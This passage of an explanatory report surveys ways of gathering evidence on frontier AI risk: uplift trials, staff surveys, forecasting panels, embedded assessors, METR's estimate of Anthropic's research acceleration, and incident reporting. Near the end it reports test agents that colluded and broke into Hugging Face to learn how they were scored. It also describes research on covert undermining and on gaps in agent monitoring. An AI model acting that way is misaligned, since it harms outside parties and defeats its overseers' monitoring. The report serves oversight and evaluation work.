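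The control group's 6.6% doesn't go out of date when a developer releases a new model, because it describes novices working without AI, so researchers can use it to plan the next trial. If 7% succeed without AI, a trial needs about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 14%, but only about 80 per group to detect a rise to 22%. A repeat of the same size in 2026 could therefore detect a large rise in the success rate with AI, but would probably miss a doubling.

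Even a large jump would not show that novices could make a weapon, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks as separate exercises rather than as one project. But a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR's trials with software developers had a different problem. For the first trial, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to speed them up, according to Fortune. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. That result applies to tools that developers have long since replaced.

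METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals included zero, and METR considered the data unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

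Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on seven of them and nine hours on the other three, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", partly because many developers now run several AI agents at once and can't easily say how long any one task took.

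METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also have each developer do all their tasks either with or without AI, instead of assigning each task separately. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI most would be even less likely to sign up.

Biology trials with novices are less exposed to this for now, because the participants aren't used to doing laboratory work with AI. Only four people in Active Site's control group reported occasionally using AI to study. But "the internet without AI" is becoming an artificial condition, and Hong and colleagues had to block search engines' AI summaries to create it. This artificial condition may even be useful for early warning, because a control group that works as people did before AI gives every later trial the same starting point.

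### Biologists working with Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in two small trials with biologists who had PhD-level training but no background in weapons. In one, participants had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical mistakes, any of which would make the protocol fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical mistakes notable.

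That mark had been 4.5 in earlier rounds, and Mythos Preview would have passed it. Anthropic changed it in the system card for Opus 4.6, before it had this result, and explained that the stricter mark better represents the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into physical work. That is reasonable, since a protocol with four fatal mistakes won't work. But anyone using 4.5 as a warning threshold lost it one model before the average fell below it.

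The trial is also too small and variable to rank models of similar ability. The group with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. That difference is almost half the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Outside graders found no plan that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. All ten had the model, so the trial compared Mythos Preview with earlier models rather than with working without AI.

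Anthropic also relied on expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. More than a dozen people took part, including virologists and immunologists. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. This rating met Anthropic's published threshold for possible help with known weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. The experts found the model good at pulling together published research but poor at telling promising ideas from bad ones.

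Red teaming has no control group, so each expert has to guess how they would have done without the model. Several thought the model helped most in areas where the user knew least. One pointed out that this could be an illusion, because people outside their own field are worse at spotting errors.

### Sixteen colleagues

For AI research, Anthropic relied even more on opinion. To judge Opus 4.6, it asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

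Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It concluded that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 0 of 15 plus one unclear reply. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had carelessly ticked "unlikely" got no chance to reconsider. METR had no evidence that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

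The survey's wording was a bigger problem. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also thought the framing could push answers down, since respondents were told at the start that the survey was a main input to the decision and were asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

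The respondents were also judging their own employer's product, which could bias them either way. Staff may want the release to go smoothly, be proud of the model, or have joined the company because they worried about AI. Outsiders have less of a stake but don't know the work. Even honest staff can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The other evidence it relied on included its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

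Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. The total, five of 18, compares with five of 16 in the first answers about Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was much stronger than Opus 4.6, so the survey seems to be a poor way to detect progress, unless the two groups interpreted the question very differently.

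### Fewer than ten experts

Biology has a similar shortage of judges. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence for the company's judgment on novel weapons. They agreed that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but found that the judgment relied heavily on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three on chemical weapons. They also criticised Anthropic for not describing any outside check of this judgment before the release.

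Suppose one qualified expert in five would notice that a model offers a serious new route to a weapon. If experts judge independently, everyone on a panel of three will miss it about half the time. That falls to 13% for a panel of nine and about 1% for a panel of 20. In practice, experts share training and blind spots, so adding more of them helps less than this.

The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests, which involved designing RNA sequences. They estimated that the people who set the human baseline had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the score understates the model's ability, and the assessment has to rely even more on the experts' judgment.

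### Panels of forecasters

Another option is to ask a larger group for numerical predictions and check them against the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before Active Site published its trial. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

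| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups could be due to chance. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The same mistake could affect red teaming, where an expert who rates a model's advice as actionable may be imagining a more capable reader.

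A panel can also estimate how a trial's result changes the risk of harm, which the trial alone can't do. The forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3% before learning the result and 0.2% after. They also said how other results would change their forecasts. If a future trial found that 25% of participants succeed with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. A regulator could use such estimates to decide before a trial which result should trigger action.

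However, nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% for a single year. The panel's other predictions show how strongly one result can anchor people. After learning the outcome, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those are very small gains for a period in which AI has improved much faster than most people expected. Only new trials can show whether the forecasts are too low.

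### Are trials too slow to guide releases?

The table compares the methods, using the examples above.

| Method | People | Time | Cost | Closeness to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | 153 | eight weeks, plus over a year of work by the team | $1.9 million | real laboratory work, but in separate steps |
| METR's second developer trial | 57 | months | $50 an hour per developer, total unpublished | real programming work, not whole research projects |
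| Anthropic's protocol trial | 28 | three days | unpublished | a written plan |
| Expert red teaming | over a dozen | unpublished | unpublished | opinions on the model's advice |
| Staff survey | 16 | unpublished | mostly staff time | opinions about replacing a colleague |
| Forecasting panel | 77 | two surveys three months apart | unpublished | predictions of trials and outbreaks |

The laboratory trial is the best of these on most counts. About 95% of the AI group failed the core tasks, so there is plenty of headroom. The control group makes results comparable from one trial to the next, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. (Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had seats on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

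The trial's weakness is how long it took. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers counted four new leading models released while it was running. The paper came out six months after the last session. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so no trial like this can be used to decide whether to release a particular model.

Cost is less of an obstacle than the shortage of people who can run a complicated trial well. The author estimates that a leading virology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another biology benchmark $2.9 million, and models tend to beat such benchmarks within months.

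To solve the timing problem, the author proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to calibrate faster tests. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a quick test, and in a trial they raise novices' success by 0, 5 and 15 points. A new model that scores 80% would then probably raise success by about 15 points, and the developer would know this within a day.

This can work only if the quick test still leaves room for higher scores, since a saturated test would give all three models nearly the same score. Some quick tests do, such as the virology questions with images, on which Mythos Preview scored 57%. The protocol trial could also be used, since it takes days rather than months.

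Calibration also takes more trials than anyone has run. Active Site's trial gave one rough estimate for a mixture of models, not a curve. Adding a model to an existing trial is fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed, but each model needs its own group of participants. The newest model will usually be stronger than any in the last trial, so researchers have to extrapolate its uplift. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the best time horizon on software tasks would triple between trials held six months apart.

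The author accepts that developers would sometimes run a higher risk for a few months while waiting for a trial's results. That may be tolerable when a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, as it can with a model that runs only on its own servers. But a developer can't take back an open-weights model after releasing it, even if a trial later finds large uplift.

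## Assessors inside laboratories, disclosure and incident reports

Developers often have evidence about a model long before any outside trial could finish. Their staff use new models before customers do, and the companies hold training records, monitoring logs and the scores of models they never release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders see some of this material and publish conclusions about it.

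Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. By then the model may already have done damage inside the company, and testing the model alone can't show whether the company's monitoring works.

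### What the assessors may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require redactions. It likens the team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

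OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. The table draws on the companies' and assessors' descriptions, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes several of them. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly undermine their developers, and whether anyone would notice | six people for four months, two public reports |
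| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | can test saved versions of the model from partway through training |
| Transluce | whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, some to the public |

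Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish those requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

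That last restriction reduces early warning the most, because the unreleased models are usually the most advanced. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer.

Apollo Research negotiated a different compromise with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

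### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge.

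Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and could refuse individual requests. METR didn't try out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. It learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

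Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025/points gained per year before

The main analysis estimated that the index is now rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

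The acceleration METR calculates depends heavily on the earlier pace, because METR divides by it. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 13 points a year, a rise of 19 points is an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

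Most of the METR team concluded from the index and from evidence METR could not publish that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

#### How much was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, and that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said AI made it practical to try ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

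In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Personal productivity is also a poor measure of the pace of progress, as Anthropic itself had argued about an earlier model.

The 80% matters for Anthropic's AI-research threshold, which requires a doubled pace of progress and a plausible link to automation. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In that case, Anthropic could have reached the threshold if the total speedup counts, but not if AI alone has to double the pace. Under either reading, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values that would meet the threshold and values that would not.

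Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate but gave readers little indication that the estimate was so close to 2.

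In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large speedup in AI research before full automation.

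### How much of this a reader can check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

| METR's finding | Basis | What an outsider can check |
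|---|---|---|
| The index is rising 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | scores of released models, on public indices |
| Computing power is not the cause | internal records of computing use | very little |
| AI caused about 80% of the speedup | interviews, partly redacted data and judgment | very little |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | analysis that Anthropic largely redacted | very little |
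| Anthropic's August report understated the speedup | the private version of that report | the passages METR was able to quote |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because its estimate relies partly on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are also consistent with Anthropic making one jump with Mythos and otherwise keeping its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. Outsiders may be able to check part of the estimate once Anthropic releases models of similar strength, but the warning will be months old by then.

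Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good in this case, because a detailed account of what makes AI research faster could speed up the process METR was investigating. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it had commercial reasons to care about what the report contained. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

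Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and apart from what the report notes, none of them removed anything important to its conclusions. METR was assessing whether AI agents might misbehave inside the companies, and such evidence is probably embarrassing more often than it is useful to a competitor.

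Outsiders have already changed their minds because of the November assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did. He finds doubts about AI's share of the speedup only partly comforting. If progress really has doubled and AI was not the cause, progress must have become easier to make, which would also help a later feedback loop.

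### Anthropic's three measurements

A company can also publish a few figures regularly and let outsiders verify them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three: how much AI research AI performs itself, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It includes a first snapshot of all three at Anthropic. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to the figure that made headlines (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

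A share like this can't exceed 100%, and it is currently 74 points below that limit. Its meaning depends on whether the company counts tasks or working time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If those 26 take two hours each and the other 74 take 20 hours each, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the working time. The company could change the reported share by switching from one measure to the other, even if people worked exactly as before, so an outside evaluator has to check the definition as well as the number.

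The economics and AI writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. The measurement is useful for this kind of forecast, provided that Anthropic keeps counting in the same way.

Oversight is harder to measure. A company might report that a monitor reads 99% of its agents' actions, but the monitor could still miss most of the dangerous ones, so someone has to test it with planted examples of bad behaviour. Computing power is easier to count, and it could give the earliest warning of the three because a company has to assign computers to a large training run before the run produces a model, though it would not show how capable that model will be.

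Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor these figures. If other developers publish theirs, they will need shared definitions before anyone can compare the companies.

### What governments test and require

Governments can demand evidence that companies would rather keep private. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release for testing, which includes a classified benchmarking process. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains why the framework may not be voluntary. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

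Secrecy makes sense for some of these tests, because a good set of questions about building weapons could help someone build them. But in this case, outsiders can't tell whether models have saturated the test. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public can see that a model came out late or with restrictions, but not which result caused the delay or restrictions.

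Three states have passed laws that rely more on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two in the table, and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the third in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
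| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | start of 2027 | undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law may still deter companies from hiding incidents, because a company that hides one also risks lawsuits and bad publicity.

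METR works at Anthropic by invitation, which the company can withdraw. Illinois's audits are the closest compulsory equivalent. Their timing is a problem because, if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models in January 2028 will be able to finish tasks about twelve times as long as they could in December 2026.

### Incidents as warnings

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

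A break-in is much stronger evidence than a high test score because it happens in the real world, so there is no question of whether the result carries over. Incidents also don't saturate, and they can reveal behaviour that no evaluator thought to test for. But this one gave Hugging Face no time to prepare. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which is fair with respect to later, worse incidents. An incident is a useful warning when it does little harm but the same weakness could have caused much more.

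The number of incidents alone is a poor measure of how safe agents are. Suppose agents cause one serious incident per million runs. If companies go from 10 million runs a year to 100 million, the count rises from 10 to 100 although the agents are no worse. If the companies also get better at noticing incidents, the count rises further, and the most careful company may look the most dangerous. To be useful, a count would have to come with the number of runs and some estimate of how many incidents the company misses.

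Companies may miss many incidents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing. An agent that misbehaved during those runs might never have appeared in an incident report. Reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days do little good while a problem goes unnoticed, and the lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters lasted 11 months.

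### Compared with a public scoreboard

The table compares these sources of evidence with an ordinary public benchmark on the four conditions from the first section.

| | Headroom | Comparability over time | Independent scorer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | often gone within a few years | good while the tasks stay the same | often | short, since it mostly covers released models |
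| Embedded assessors | no fixed ceiling | weak, since questions and access change | yes, but the company controls access | potentially months before release |
| Anthropic's measurements | plenty so far | good if the definitions stay the same | planned | longest for computing power |
| US pre-release tests | secret | secret | the government | up to 30 days before release |
| Incident reports | no ceiling | poor without the amount of use | usually not, since companies report on themselves | none for the first victim |

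Embedded assessors do best on lead time, the condition that public tests meet worst, but they are weak on comparability. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. In six months, METR could use the same method to recalculate Anthropic's acceleration, but a judgment based on fifteen interviews would be much harder to repeat.

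### Trusting a few readers

Privileged access has already led to one improvement. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A public benchmark could not have found that gap because it was in the company's procedures.

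The objection to assessors inside laboratories is that the public now has to trust a few people who depend on the company's cooperation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

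METR's conduct so far partly addresses this concern. It wrote that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, and it told readers they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." An assessor anxious to please its host would have left out both. But METR still has limited staff and no power to insist on access, and Anthropic could end the arrangement after a report it disliked.

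Comparable schemes elsewhere suggest that voluntary access can last if companies gain from it. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has rated the crash safety of new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part because a good rating helps sales. Euro NCAP's tests are standardised, though, so buyers can compare cars without knowing anything about the testers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would move AI assessments in that direction by having developers make specific safety claims for assessors to confirm or refute.

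Some commentators want the government to read the material withheld from the public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. A second team of assessors could review the redacted evidence without seeing METR's conclusions. METR's own team did not all agree about the doubled pace, so a second team might well arrive at a different figure. Anthropic could publish both estimates without revealing how it trains its models, so that readers could see how much the estimate depends on who assesses the evidence.
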